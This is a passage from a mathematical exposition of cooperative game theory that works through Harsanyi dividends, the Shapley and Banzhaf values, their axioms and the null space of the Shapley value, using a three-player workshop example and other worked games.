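We can draw a three-player game as a Venn diagram with one circle for each player. In the workshop, the part of circle 1 outside the other circles has the label d(1) = 4. The overlap of circles 1 and 2 outside circle 3 has d(12) = 4, and the region where all three circles meet has d(123) = −1. To find the worth of a coalition, we add the labels of all regions outside the non-members' circles. For players 1 and 2, we leave out all of circle 3 and get d(1) + d(2) + d(12) = 4 + 2 + 4 = 10.

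The total for circle 1, 4 + 4 + 2 − 1 = 9, is the amount the group would lose if player 1 left, since players 2 and 3 would earn only 2 of the 11 without player 1. Readers used to Venn diagrams might mistake this total for player 1's worth.

The bigger problem is that dividends can be negative, but areas cannot. One remedy is to draw two diagrams, one for the positive dividends and one for the absolute values of the negative ones. Dehez uses the same separation to write every game as the difference between two positive games (games with no negative dividends). Circles also fail with four players, because four circles divide the plane into at most 14 regions and the diagram needs 16, including the region outside all the circles.

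### Gloves and votes

Two standard games show where negative dividends come from. In the first, players 1 and 2 each own a right glove, player 3 owns a left glove, and a matching pair sells for 1. In the second, three players vote by majority, and a coalition is worth 1 if it has the two or more members needed to pass a motion.

| Coalition | Gloves: worth | Gloves: dividend | Majority: worth | Majority: dividend |
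|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 123 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The glove game is u_13 + u_23 − u_123. The first two terms are there because either right glove makes a pair with player 3's left glove. Together they would give the grand coalition 2, but player 3 has only one left glove, so the last term subtracts 1. Players 1 and 2 are perfect substitutes, since player 3 needs only one of them.

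The dividend d(12) does not show this, because it is 0. Without a left glove, one right glove sells for nothing, and so do two. Dehez calls player i necessary for player j if j adds nothing to any coalition without i. Every coalition with j but without i then has a dividend of 0, which follows from a lemma that Dehez takes from van den Brink, van der Laan and Vasil'ev. Player 3 is necessary for both of the others, so every nonzero dividend in the glove game belongs to a coalition that contains player 3. In general, a pair's dividend shows only how two players interact when nobody else is present. Other measures average their interaction over the possible coalitions of other players.

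The three-voter majority game is u_12 + u_13 + u_23 − 2u_123. Each pair can pass the motion, so the first three terms add up to 3 for the grand coalition. The motion can pass only once, so the grand coalition is worth 1, and the last term subtracts the extra 2. Any voter can replace any other in this game, whereas nobody can replace player 3 in the glove game.

If single players are worth 0, as in both of these games, d(123) is negative exactly when the worths of the three pairs add up to more than v(123). Dehez also gives this condition. The pairs' worths add up to 2 in the glove game and 3 in the majority game, and v(123) is 1 in both. To apply the test to the workshop, we first subtract what the players earn alone. The pairs then gain 4, 2 and 0, which add up to 6, more than the 5 that all three gain together.

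In larger groups, some terms correct earlier corrections, and their signs are harder to interpret. With five voters, each coalition of three has a dividend of 1 and each coalition of four has 1 − 4 = −3. There are ten coalitions of three and five of four, so their dividends sum to 10 − 15 = −5. The grand coalition's worth is 1, so its own dividend must be 6. Adding a fifth voter to a coalition of four doesn't change its worth, yet the grand coalition's dividend is positive and six times the largest worth in the game.

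### A negative dividend is not a loss

The workshop's d(123) is −1, but the three players do well to work together. Several comparisons are possible:

| What we compare with the 11 earned by all three | Amount | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone working alone | 6 | 5 |
| The best split into smaller groups | 10 | 1 |
| The dividends of all smaller groups | 12 | −1 |

The players could earn the 6 or the 10. They could not earn the 12 by staying in smaller groups, because it includes both player 1's gain with player 2 and player 1's gain with player 3. The dividend of −1 means that these gains partly interfere with each other, but it gives no one a reason to leave.

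A positive dividend can also accompany a loss. Suppose that three street musicians each earn 1 when they play alone, but any two or three of them on the same corner drown each other out and earn nothing. Each pair has a dividend of 0 − 2 = −2. The dividend of all three is 0 − 3 + 6 = 3, even though they lose all their earnings by playing together. The three pair dividends subtract 6 from the solo earnings of 3, so the last dividend must add 3 to bring the total to 0. For a pair, the sign of the dividend shows whether the members gain by joining up, but this doesn't hold for larger coalitions.

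The right comparison also depends on what the players can do at the same time. Besner considers three companies that hold patents and can use the same patent in several joint ventures at once. Alone, companies 1, 2 and 3 earn 0, 1 and 4. Companies 1 and 2 together earn 2, companies 1 and 3 earn 6, companies 2 and 3 earn 9, and all three earn 18. The Harsanyi dividend of all three is 6. But the three pairs can operate side by side and earn 2 + 6 + 9 = 17, so a single venture of all three earns only 1 more.

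Besner calls this difference of 1 the grand dividend and bases a different payoff rule on it. For the workshop, the grand dividend would be 11 − 18 = −7. That figure has little practical meaning, because player 1 cannot give a full week to each of two partners.

### Starting from nobody or from everybody

The dividends build up from the empty coalition, so d(1) is what player 1 earns alone. We could also start with all the players and measure what the group loses when a coalition leaves, which is v(N) minus the worth of the players who stay. These losses also form a game, since nothing is lost when nobody leaves, and the usual recursion gives its dividends.

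| Coalition | Worth | Dividend | Loss if it leaves | Dividend of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 10 | 4 | 11 | −3 |
| 13 | 6 | 2 | 9 | −1 |
| 23 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 123 | 11 | −1 | 11 | −1 |

The partnership between players 1 and 2 has a dividend of 4 by one method and −3 by the other. The group loses 9 if only player 1 leaves and 5 if only player 2 leaves. If both leave, it loses 11 instead of 14, because it loses their joint income only once. The difference is 3 instead of 4 because this comparison includes player 3.

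Players 2 and 3 together had a dividend of 0, but their dividend is 1 when it is calculated from what the group loses if players leave. If only one of them leaves, player 1 has more time for the other. If both leave, player 1 has nobody to spend that time with, so the group loses 7, which is 1 more than the sum of the losses when each leaves alone, 5 + 1 = 6.

In the glove game, starting from everybody and removing players shows that players 1 and 2 are substitutes, which d(12) does not show. Removing player 3 reduces the value by 1. Removing one right glove leaves the value unchanged, but removing both reduces it by 1. The losses therefore form the game u_3 + u_12 − u_123, in which the coalition {1, 2} has a dividend of 1. Neither starting point is correct in general. Someone deciding whether to found a business will want to start from nobody, and someone deciding whom to lay off will want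 to start from everybody.

Dividends can even depend on how we treat the empty coalition. *Beyond Shapley Values* allows the empty coalition to have a nonzero worth, so its formula for a pair's dividend subtracts v(∅) as well. Suppose the workshop receives an extra 1 a week from a subtenant, whether or not anyone is working. If we credit the rent to the empty coalition too, the other dividends stay the same. If we add it only to the seven non-empty coalitions, the single players' dividends become 5, 3 and 1, the pairs' become 3, 1 and −1, and d(123) rises from −1 to 0, although the players work together exactly as before.

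### How errors grow

If the measured worths have independent errors with variance σ², the error in the dividend of a t-player coalition has variance (2^t − 1)σ². At t = 10, its standard deviation is about 32 times that of the error in a single worth. To estimate the dividend as precisely as one measurement estimates a worth, we would have to measure each of the 1,023 worths 1,023 times, which is more than a million measurements.

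Rough data can leave the sign of a dividend uncertain even with only three players. If the workshop's figures were rounded to the nearest 100 euros, each rounding error would have a standard deviation of about 0.29. With independent errors, the standard deviation of d(123) would be about 0.76, so an estimate of −1 would be weak evidence that the true dividend is negative.

Errors with a simple pattern do less harm. If the books overstate player 1's contribution by 0.5 in every coalition, only d(1) is wrong. If the worths of all non-empty coalitions are 0.5 too high, each dividend is too high or too low by exactly 0.5, however large the coalition. How far the dividends of large coalitions can be trusted therefore depends partly on whether the errors come from one shared source or many separate ones.

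### Evidence instead of earnings

Glenn Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976) uses the same mathematics to represent degrees of belief. Instead of players, there are possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true. Each set of answers has a mass, which is the share of the evidence that supports that set but no smaller set within it. The masses add up to 1. The degree of belief in a set is the total mass of its subsets, including the set itself. Belief corresponds to worth and mass to the dividend, so Möbius inversion recovers the masses from the beliefs.

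Suppose a detective knows that one of three suspects is the thief. The detective puts a mass of 0.2 on suspect 1, 0.5 on the set of suspects 1 and 2, and the remaining 0.3 on all three. The 0.5 goes to suspects 1 and 2 together because the thief seems to have been left-handed and both of them are. The belief that the thief is suspect 1 or suspect 2 is then 0.7. The belief in suspect 1 is 0.2, and the belief in suspect 2 is 0 because no evidence points to suspect 2 in particular.

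A mass is an amount of evidence, so it cannot be negative. Belief functions are therefore the positive games in which the grand coalition is worth 1. The majority game is not a belief function. If its worths were beliefs, the detective would be certain that the thief is suspect 1 or 2, and also certain that the thief is suspect 1 or 3. Together these imply that suspect 1 is the thief, but the belief in suspect 1 is 0. The glove game has the same problem with suspect 3.

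## How does the decomposition determine the Shapley value and other payoff rules?

A payoff rule turns the 2^n − 1 worths of a game into n payoffs. If the rule is linear, meaning it respects addition and scaling, its payoffs in the unanimity games determine its payoffs in every other game. Choosing a linear rule therefore amounts to choosing how to share each dividend. In 1953 Shapley proved that four axioms leave only one choice.

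### Marginal contributions and null players

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S without i is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the amount that i adds by joining. In the workshop these amounts are:

| Player | Joins nobody | Joins one other player | Joins both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 with player 2, 6 with player 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 with player 1, 2 with player 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 with player 1, 0 with player 2 | 1 |

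Each entry is a sum of dividends. When player 1 joins player 2, the new coalition gains the dividends d(1) = 4 and d(12) = 4, for a total of 8. In general, when player i joins a coalition S, the new coalition gains the dividends of all coalitions that consist of i and any members of S.

A null player is one whose marginal contribution to every coalition is 0. Dehez notes that this happens exactly when every coalition containing the player has a dividend of 0. In the workshop, player 3 earns nothing alone but is not null, because the van adds 2 to what player 1 earns. Player 3 is null in the game 4u_12, which is one part of the workshop.

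Two players are interchangeable if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them.

### The four axioms and Shapley's proof

The axioms for a payoff rule are:

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: interchangeable players receive equal payoffs.
- Null player: a null player receives 0.
- Additivity: each player's payoff in v + w is the sum of that player's payoffs in v and in w.

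Shapley himself used three axioms (*Shapley value*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics), because one of them covered both efficiency and null players.

The proof starts with a single multiple of a unanimity game, c · u_T. A player outside T changes no coalition's worth, so the null player axiom gives that player 0. Any two members of T are interchangeable, because a coalition missing either one is worth 0. By symmetry, all members of T receive the same amount. The grand coalition is worth c, so by efficiency each member receives c/|T|. The argument also works if c is negative; the members then share a loss.

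Every game is the sum of the games d(T) · u_T, so additivity gives the payoffs in all games at once. Writing φ_i for the payoff of player i, we get

φ_i(v) = Σ_{T ∋ i} d(T)/|T|,

where the sum runs over all coalitions T that contain i. This payoff rule is the Shapley value. In the workshop it gives:

| Part of the game | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4u_1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2u_2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
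| 4u_12 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2u_13 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −u_123 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Total | 20/3 | 11/3 | 2/3 |

The players receive about 667, 367 and 67 euros a week.

The proof so far shows only that no other rule can satisfy the axioms, so we still have to check that this one does. It is efficient because it distributes each dividend in full and the dividends add up to v(N). Null players receive nothing because every coalition containing them has dividend 0. If i and j are interchangeable, replacing i by j in a coalition leaves its dividend unchanged, so their payoffs are equal. Additivity holds because each coalition's dividend in v + w is the sum of its dividends in v and w.

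The unanimity games are a convenient basis because the first three axioms fully determine the payoffs in each one. In the game e_12, by contrast, player 3 is not null, because joining players 1 and 2 reduces their worth to zero. Symmetry and efficiency then imply only that the payoffs are x, x and −2x, with x undetermined.

Shapley stated the theorem for superadditive games, those in which separate coalitions never lose by merging, according to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*. The term −u_123 is not such a game, so the proof needs a small detour. We move it to the other side:

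v + u_123 = 4u_1 + 2u_2 + 4u_12 + 2u_13.

Now every game in the equation is superadditive. Additivity gives the total payoffs on the right, and subtracting the payoffs in u_123 gives those in v. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* gives a simpler proof, as well as axioms that determine the value when only voting games are considered. Additivity is of little use there, since the sum of two voting games can give a coalition a worth of 2.

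### Averaging over orders of arrival

The Shapley value is better known as an average. Suppose the players arrive one at a time in a random order, and each receives their marginal contribution to those already present. The six possible orders in the workshop give these payoffs:

| Order of arrival | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
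| 2, 1, 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 20/3 | 11/3 | 2/3 |

The averages agree with the shares of dividends on every game because both methods are linear and agree on the unanimity games, which form a basis. In u_T, the member of T who arrives last receives the whole worth of 1. Each member is equally likely to be last, so each receives 1/|T| on average, which is also its share of the dividend.

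The lecture notes *The Shapley value* group the orders by the set S of players who arrive before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the players before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after, so

φ_i(v) = Σ_{S ∌ i} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

This version doesn't require the dividends. If we already know them, the other formula is quicker, especially when most of them are 0.

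### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value gives player i the expected marginal contribution to a coalition that includes each other player independently with probability 1/2, rather than to the set of players who precede i in a random order. Player 1 therefore gets the unweighted average of 4, 8, 6 and 9, which is 27/4. Players 2 and 3 get 15/4 and 3/4.

In the unanimity game u_T, a member of T contributes 1 if the other |T| − 1 members are all present. The probability of this is 1/2^(|T|−1), so the Banzhaf value is

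β_i(v) = Σ_{T ∋ i} d(T)/2^(|T|−1).

The Banzhaf value divides the dividends of single players and pairs as the Shapley value does, but it gives each member of a three-player coalition a quarter of the dividend instead of a third and leaves the remaining quarter unassigned. In the workshop this dividend is −1, so the players bear only 3/4 of the loss, and their payoffs add up to 11.25 although together they earn only 11.

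That would be a serious fault in a rule for dividing money, but it matters less for voting, the use for which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed the measure in 1965. In the five-voter majority game, each voter has a Banzhaf value of 3/8, the probability of casting the deciding vote if the other four vote by tossing coins. These probabilities need not add up to 1, and here they add up to 1.875. The Shapley value gives each voter 1/5.

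### Weighted Shapley values

Shapley also considered players who are alike in the game but differ in a way v leaves out, such as effort or bargaining ability. Each player i has a positive weight w_i, and the members of T share d(T) in proportion to their weights. If player 1 has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, player 1 takes two thirds of d(12) and d(13) but bears half of the loss d(123). The payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are 7.5, 3.08 and 0.42.

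Dehez describes a lottery that produces the same payoffs. Each player puts tickets into a bag, one for each unit of their weight. Someone draws all the tickets one by one, and a player "arrives" when their last ticket is drawn. Players with more tickets tend to arrive later. With weights 1, 2 and 3, there are 60 possible sequences of draws, and the player with weight 3 arrives last in half of them.

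A player with weight 0 always arrives before those with positive weights. If only one player has weight 0, that player receives what they earn alone. If two players have weight 0, the rule is ambiguous because their shares of a joint dividend depend on how quickly each weight approaches 0.

Guillermo Owen noticed in 1968 that a larger weight can reduce a player's payoff. In the glove game u_13 + u_23 − u_123, suppose the others have weight 1 and player 1, who owns a right glove, has weight w. Player 1 then receives w/(w + 1) − w/(w + 2), which is 1/6 at w = 1 but only about 0.08 at w = 10. As w grows, player 1's share of the loss from u_123 soon rises faster than their share of the gain from u_13. A larger weight can't reduce a player's payoff if all dividends of coalitions with two or more members are non-negative. Dehez mentions a variant by Haeringer in which a higher weight raises a player's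 share of positive dividends and lowers their share of negative ones.

### The Harsanyi set

A weighted Shapley value uses one list of weights to divide every coalition's dividend. We can also choose the shares separately for each coalition. The Harsanyi set of a game contains every list of payoffs obtained by dividing each coalition's dividend among its members in non-negative shares that add up to 1. All these lists are efficient and give null players nothing.

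According to Dehez, Vasil'ev studied this set in Russian papers of 1975 and 1978, and Hammer, Peled and Sorensen studied it independently in 1977 under the name "selectope". Derks, Haller and Peters made it widely known in 2000, before they had heard of Vasil'ev's work.

The set is large even for the workshop. Player 1 can receive anything from 3 to 10, player 2 from 1 to 6, and player 3 from −1 to 2. For example, if player 1 takes all of d(12) and d(13) while player 2 bears the whole loss d(123), the payoffs are 10, 1 and 0. No order of arrival, or average of orders, produces these payoffs, because player 1 never adds more than 9 on arrival. But every order corresponds to a split of the dividends in which each coalition's whole dividend goes to its last member to arrive.

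*Beyond Shapley Values* recommends using this freedom when explaining the output of machine-learning models. The players are a model's input variables, and v(S) can be the share of the variation in the output that the variables in S account for. In one of the paper's examples, the output is X₁ + X₂, where the two variables are independent and equally variable. A third variable, X₃, has no effect on the output but has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁. The Shapley values of X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 0.34, 0.50 and 0.16.

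The 0.16 comes from two dividends. On its own, X₃ accounts for 0.32 of the variation because it predicts X₁, so d(3) = 0.32. It adds nothing once X₁ is known, so d(13) = −0.32. The Shapley value splits this correction equally between X₁ and X₃, which leaves X₃ with 0.16. If X₃ took the whole correction, the credits would be 0.50, 0.50 and 0, the same as under the proportional method that the paper prefers. The null player axiom doesn't rule out giving X₃ credit, because X₃ is not a null player in this game. The paper concludes that efficiency is the only Shapley axiom with a clear purpose in such work, and that the choice of v matters more than the choice of rule. The example supports the second point particularly well, since the axioms apply only once v is chosen.

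### One number for each group: the potential

Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, derive the Shapley value from a single function. They look for a number P(S) for each group of players S, with P(∅) = 0, such that the players' marginal contributions to P add up to what the group earns:

Σ_{i ∈ S} [P(S) − P(S without i)] = v(S).

Exactly one function does this. If we already know P for all smaller groups, the equation has one unknown, and solving it gives

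P(S) = [v(S) + Σ_{i ∈ S} P(S without i)] / |S|.

They call this function the potential. In terms of dividends it is

P(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} d(T)/|T|.

When player i leaves, P loses the terms for the coalitions containing i, and these terms sum to i's Shapley value. For the workshop, P(123) = 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 − 1/3 = 26/3, while P(23) = 2, P(13) = 5 and P(12) = 8. Subtracting each of the last three numbers from 26/3 again gives Shapley values of 20/3, 11/3 and 2/3 for players 1, 2 and 3.

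This derivation uses neither symmetry nor additivity. Its strong assumption is that the same function P determines the payoffs in every group. As a result, for any two players, each one's departure changes the other's payoff by the same amount. If player 2 leaves the workshop, player 1's payoff falls from 20/3 to 5, a loss of 5/3. If player 1 leaves instead, player 2's payoff falls from 11/3 to 2, also a loss of 5/3. Each loses a share of the dividends of the coalitions containing both, 4/2 − 1/3, and these shares are equal. The lecture notes credit Roger Myerson with proving that the Shapley value is the only efficient rule with this property.

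Faigle and Grabisch show that every linear rule is the Shapley value of a suitably transformed game. To get the Banzhaf value, we multiply each dividend by |T|/2^(|T|−1) and then split the result equally among the members of T. This changes the workshop's last dividend from −1 to −3/4, so the grand coalition is worth 11.25 in the new game, which equals the sum of the Banzhaf payoffs.

### The multilinear extension

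Owen found another compact form in *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (1972). Suppose that each player i takes part with probability x_i, independently of the others. The expected worth of the group that forms is a function f of these probabilities. The game u_T produces 1 exactly when every member of T takes part, so its expected worth is the product of their probabilities. The dividends are therefore the coefficients of f:

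f(x) = Σ_T d(T) · Π_{i ∈ T} x_i,

where Π means "the product of". For the workshop this is

f = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₃ − x₁x₂x₃.

The derivative of f with respect to x₁ is 4 + 4x₂ + 2x₃ − x₂x₃. It is player 1's expected marginal contribution, given the probabilities that the others take part. When every probability is 1/2, it equals 4 + 2 + 1 − 1/4 = 27/4, which is player 1's Banzhaf value.

To get the Shapley value, we set all the probabilities equal to t and average each player's expected marginal contribution over t from 0 to 1. For player 1, this contribution is 4 + 6t − t², and its average is 4 + 3 − 1/3 = 20/3. In general, a coalition T containing i adds d(T) · t^(|T|−1) to player i's expected marginal contribution, and this term averages to d(T)/|T|.

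The diagonal path corresponds to random orders of arrival. Suppose each player arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, so that all orders are equally likely. If player 1 arrives at time t, each other player has already arrived with probability t.

The extension also shows why the Shapley value is efficient but the Banzhaf value need not be. As every player's probability of taking part rises from 0 to 1 along the diagonal, f goes from 0 to v(N). The Shapley value divides each small change in f among the players, so their payoffs must add up to v(N). The Banzhaf value uses the slopes at a single point, and these need not add up to v(N).

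### The space of payoff rules

We can add and scale payoff rules just as we add and scale games. The n players' payoffs in each of the 2^n − 1 unanimity games determine a linear rule, and we can choose these payoffs freely. The linear rules therefore form a vector space of dimension n(2^n − 1), which is 21 for three players and 60 for four.

The Shapley axioms narrow the choice. If the rule doesn't depend on the players' names, all members of a coalition T receive the same amount in u_T, as do all outsiders, and both amounts depend only on the size of T. For four players, that leaves seven numbers: two for each of the sizes 1, 2 and 3, and one for the grand coalition. Efficiency then determines the members' amount from the outsiders' amount, which leaves three. In general, as Feys proves, n − 1 numbers specify an efficient, symmetric, linear rule. The null player axiom sets the outsiders'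 amounts to zero, which gives the Shapley value.

Feys chooses these numbers to measure how far a rule departs from the Shapley value towards equal division, which gives everyone v(N)/n. If T has size a, the number is ε_a, and in u_T each member receives (1 − ε_a)/a + ε_a/n and each outsider receives ε_a/n. If ε_a is the same for every size, the rule is an egalitarian Shapley value, a fixed mixture of the Shapley value and equal division. These mixtures lie on a straight line through the space of rules.

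Feys then asks how well this line describes three other rules: the Banzhaf value, equal surplus division and the solidarity value. Under equal surplus division, players keep what they earn alone and share the rest equally, which gives 5.67, 3.67 and 1.67 in the workshop. Under the solidarity value, due to Nowak and Radzik, an arriving player receives the average of the marginal contributions of everyone then present, which gives 4.83, 3.67 and 2.50.

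Feys measures the fit as the fraction of the squared distance from the Shapley value to the rule that we can cover by moving along the line. The distances use Feys's dividend-based inner product, which makes the unanimity games orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1). The last column of the table shows what the fit would be if the games e_T were orthonormal instead. All figures are for four players.

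| Rule | ε₁, ε₂, ε₃ | Squared distance from Shapley | Fit, unanimity games orthonormal | Fit, games e_T orthonormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1, 1, 1 | 4.83 | 100% | 100% |
| Solidarity | 0.64, 0.72, 0.75 | 2.19 | 99.6% | 97% |
| Equal surplus division | 0, 1, 1 | 1.83 | 38% | 2% |
| Banzhaf | not efficient | 0.15 | 1% | 3% |

The solidarity value is close to an egalitarian Shapley value under both inner products. But the figure for equal surplus division falls from 38% to 2% when we change the inner product, which puts the rule below the Banzhaf value.

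A rule can also fit poorly and still be close to the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value has the poorest fit in Feys's calculation but is by far the closest to the Shapley value, since the two differ only on dividends of coalitions of three or more players. Its fit is only 1% because the small difference between them has little to do with equal division. Feys takes this as a sign that the Banzhaf value addresses influence, which is a separate question from sharing. With more players, however, the Banzhaf fit rises towards 50%, while the fits of the other two rules approach 100%. The other half of the Banzhaf difference remains unexplained because the Banzhaf payoffs need not add up to v(N), while those of any mixture of two efficient rules always do.

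### Is there a fairness reason for additivity?

Efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom express familiar ideas about sharing. Additivity is harder to defend on those grounds because it compares payoffs in three different games without specifying who deserves what in any of them. Since it is obviously useful in the proof, readers may suspect that it was included for mathematical convenience.

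R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made a related objection in *Games and Decisions* (1957). The combined game v + w has its own structure, and people may not play it as they would play v and w separately, so there is no reason why its value should be the sum of the two separate values.

The axiom also excludes rules that people might consider fair. One such rule divides the partners' income in proportion to what each could earn alone, and uses the Shapley value if those solo earnings add up to zero. It satisfies the other three axioms. In the workshop, the solo earnings of 4, 2 and 0 lead to payoffs of 7.33, 3.67 and 0. At the weekend stall, the solo earnings are 1, 1 and 3, and the rule divides the income of 7 into 1.40, 1.40 and 4.20. If the partners combine the accounts of both businesses, the solo earnings are 5, 3 and 3, and the rule divides the income of 18 into 8.18, 4.91 and 4.91.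 Player 3 gains about 71 euros a week from the merger, although the partners' total income is unchanged.

Defenders of additivity can use the same example. If the workshop and the stall are separate projects, it seems wrong for the payoffs to depend on whether the partners keep joint or separate accounts, and under a rule that isn't additive they will argue about which to keep. Under the Shapley value, the partners get 1, 2 and 4 from the stall and 20/3, 11/3 and 2/3 from the workshop, and with joint accounts each gets the sum of their two payoffs.

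The lecture notes *The Shapley value* give two settings in which this defence works. In cost sharing, the bill for two services should be the sum of the separate bills. Under uncertainty, if the worths are expected amounts, a player's payoff should be the expected value of the payoffs in the possible outcomes. According to the notes, the axiom is open to question when v and w have no such connection.

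*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that to fix the payoffs in a game v, the axioms need to hold only for the games we can build by adding and subtracting the subgames of v, in which only some of the players are active. These games are enough because they include every term in the dividend decomposition of v. For example, if v_S is the game in which only the members of S are active, then 4u_12 = v_12 − v_1 − v_2, and the Möbius formula gives the other terms in the same way. We therefore don't have to compare the workshop with the stall or any other unrelated business, but we still have to treat the partnership of players 1 and 2 as a project that could stand alone, which is the assumption that Luce and Raiffa questioned.

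*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982), the working paper behind a 1985 article, replaces additivity and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity. Under this axiom, if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in v as in w, the player's payoff must also be at least as large in v as in w. The Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies this axiom, efficiency and symmetry.

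It follows from strong monotonicity that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games must receive the same payoff in both. The proof needs only this consequence, but it still relies on the unanimity games. For each size of coalition, Young takes the largest dividend and gives it to every coalition of that size. This produces a fully symmetric game, which we can call s. The original game is s minus some multiples of unanimity games. For the workshop, s gives 4 to each single player, 12 to each pair and 23 to all three, and

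v = s − 2u_2 − 4u_3 − 2u_13 − 4u_23.

To find player 1's payoff, we can drop the terms for coalitions without player 1, since they don't affect what player 1 adds. That leaves s − 2u_13, in which the three players earn 21. Player 2 adds the same amounts in this game as in s, where everyone receives 23/3 by symmetry and efficiency, so player 2 receives 23/3 here too. The remaining 40/3 goes to players 1 and 3, who are interchangeable, so each receives 20/3. This is also player 1's payoff in the workshop. We never added payoffs from different games. Young's general proof repeats these steps by induction on the number of terms subtracted from the symmetric game.

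Strong monotonicity is easier than additivity to present as a principle of fairness, because it ties people's rewards to what they add. But it requires a player's payoff to depend only on that player's own marginal contributions, which excludes proportional sharing just as additivity does. Basteck and Huettner (2023) instead replace additivity with the requirement that a coalition can't raise its members' total payoff through manipulation, either by reallocating worth internally or by accepting a lower worth. These results answer the charge that the Shapley value rests on mathematical convenience alone. They don't help someone who believes that proportional sharing is fair, since each set of axioms leads to the Shapley value and so excludes proportional sharing.

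## Which different games give every player the same Shapley value?

The Shapley value turns the seven worths of the workshop into three payoffs, 20/3, 11/3 and 2/3. Three payoffs are too few to determine seven worths, so other games must give the same payoffs. Game theorists call the task of finding all these games the inverse problem.

Because the Shapley value is linear, each player's Shapley value in v − v′ is their value in v minus their value in v′. The two games therefore give every player the same Shapley value exactly when every player's Shapley value in v − v′ is 0. Kleinberg and Weiss (1985), in *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value*, used this to reduce the problem to describing the null space, the set of games where every player's Shapley value is 0. Once we know the null space, we can find every game with the same Shapley values as v by adding each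 null-space game to v.

### Games that pay everyone nothing

Suppose that players 1 and 2 each pay a fee of 1/2 to join a coalition, and receive a joint prize of 1 if both join. A coalition with only one of them loses 1/2, and every other coalition breaks even. This game is u_12 − ½(u_1 + u_2). The first term adds 1/2 to the Shapley value of each of these two players and the second subtracts 1/2, so every player's Shapley value is 0.

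The same construction works for any coalition T with at least two members. Let

z_T = u_T − (1/|T|) Σ_{i ∈ T} u_i.

The Shapley value of u_T gives each member 1/|T|, which the additive game on the right cancels, so z_T is in the null space.

These games are also linearly independent. For each coalition T with two or more members, the unanimity game u_T appears only in z_T, so in a weighted sum of these games, the dividend of T is the weight of z_T. If the sum is the zero game, all its dividends are 0, so all the weights are 0 too.

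To show that the games z_T fill the null space, we start with an arbitrary game, written as the sum of its terms d(T)u_T. For each T with two or more members, we replace u_T by z_T plus the additive game that gives each member 1/|T|. Player i then collects d(i) and an equal share of every other dividend, which adds up to φ_i(v), the player's Shapley value. Hence

v = Σ_i φ_i(v) u_i + Σ_{|T| ≥ 2} d(T) z_T.

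If all the Shapley values are 0, the first sum vanishes and only games z_T remain.

The null space therefore has one dimension for each coalition with at least two members. Of the 2^n − 1 non-empty coalitions, n are single players, so the null space has 2^n − 1 − n dimensions. That is 4 of the 7 dimensions of the space of games for three players, and 1,013 of the 1,023 for ten.

### Three businesses with the same payoffs

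For the workshop, the formula gives

v = (20/3)u_1 + (11/3)u_2 + (2/3)u_3 + 4z_12 + 2z_13 + 0z_23 − z_123.

The first three terms form an additive game in which each player's worth alone is their Shapley value. The other coefficients, 4, 2, 0 and −1, are the dividends of the larger coalitions. We can replace them with any four numbers without changing the Shapley values, and every game with these Shapley values can be written this way. The second game below uses 0, 0, 2 and −1, and the third uses 0, −2, −4 and 11.

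| Coalition | Workshop: worth | Workshop: dividend | Second game: worth | Second game: dividend | Third game: worth | Third game: dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 13 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 23 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| 123 | 11 | −1 | 11 | −1 | 11 | 11 |

In the second game, player 1 earns 7 alone and gains nothing from either partner, while the van now helps player 2. In the third, every pair earns 400 euros a week less than in the workshop. No pair gains by joining up, two pairs lose, and the business is worthwhile only with all three players. Yet in all three games the Shapley value is 667 euros a week for player 1, 367 for player 2 and 67 for player 3.

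The third game has the same solo earnings as the workshop. Three-player games with the same solo earnings and payoffs can differ only if all three pairs' worths change by the same amount. This leaves the differences between the pairs' dividends unchanged, so we can still tell that players 1 and 2 are the best-matched pair, but not whether they gain from each other. With four players, we can no longer tell even which pair is best matched, as the last example below shows.

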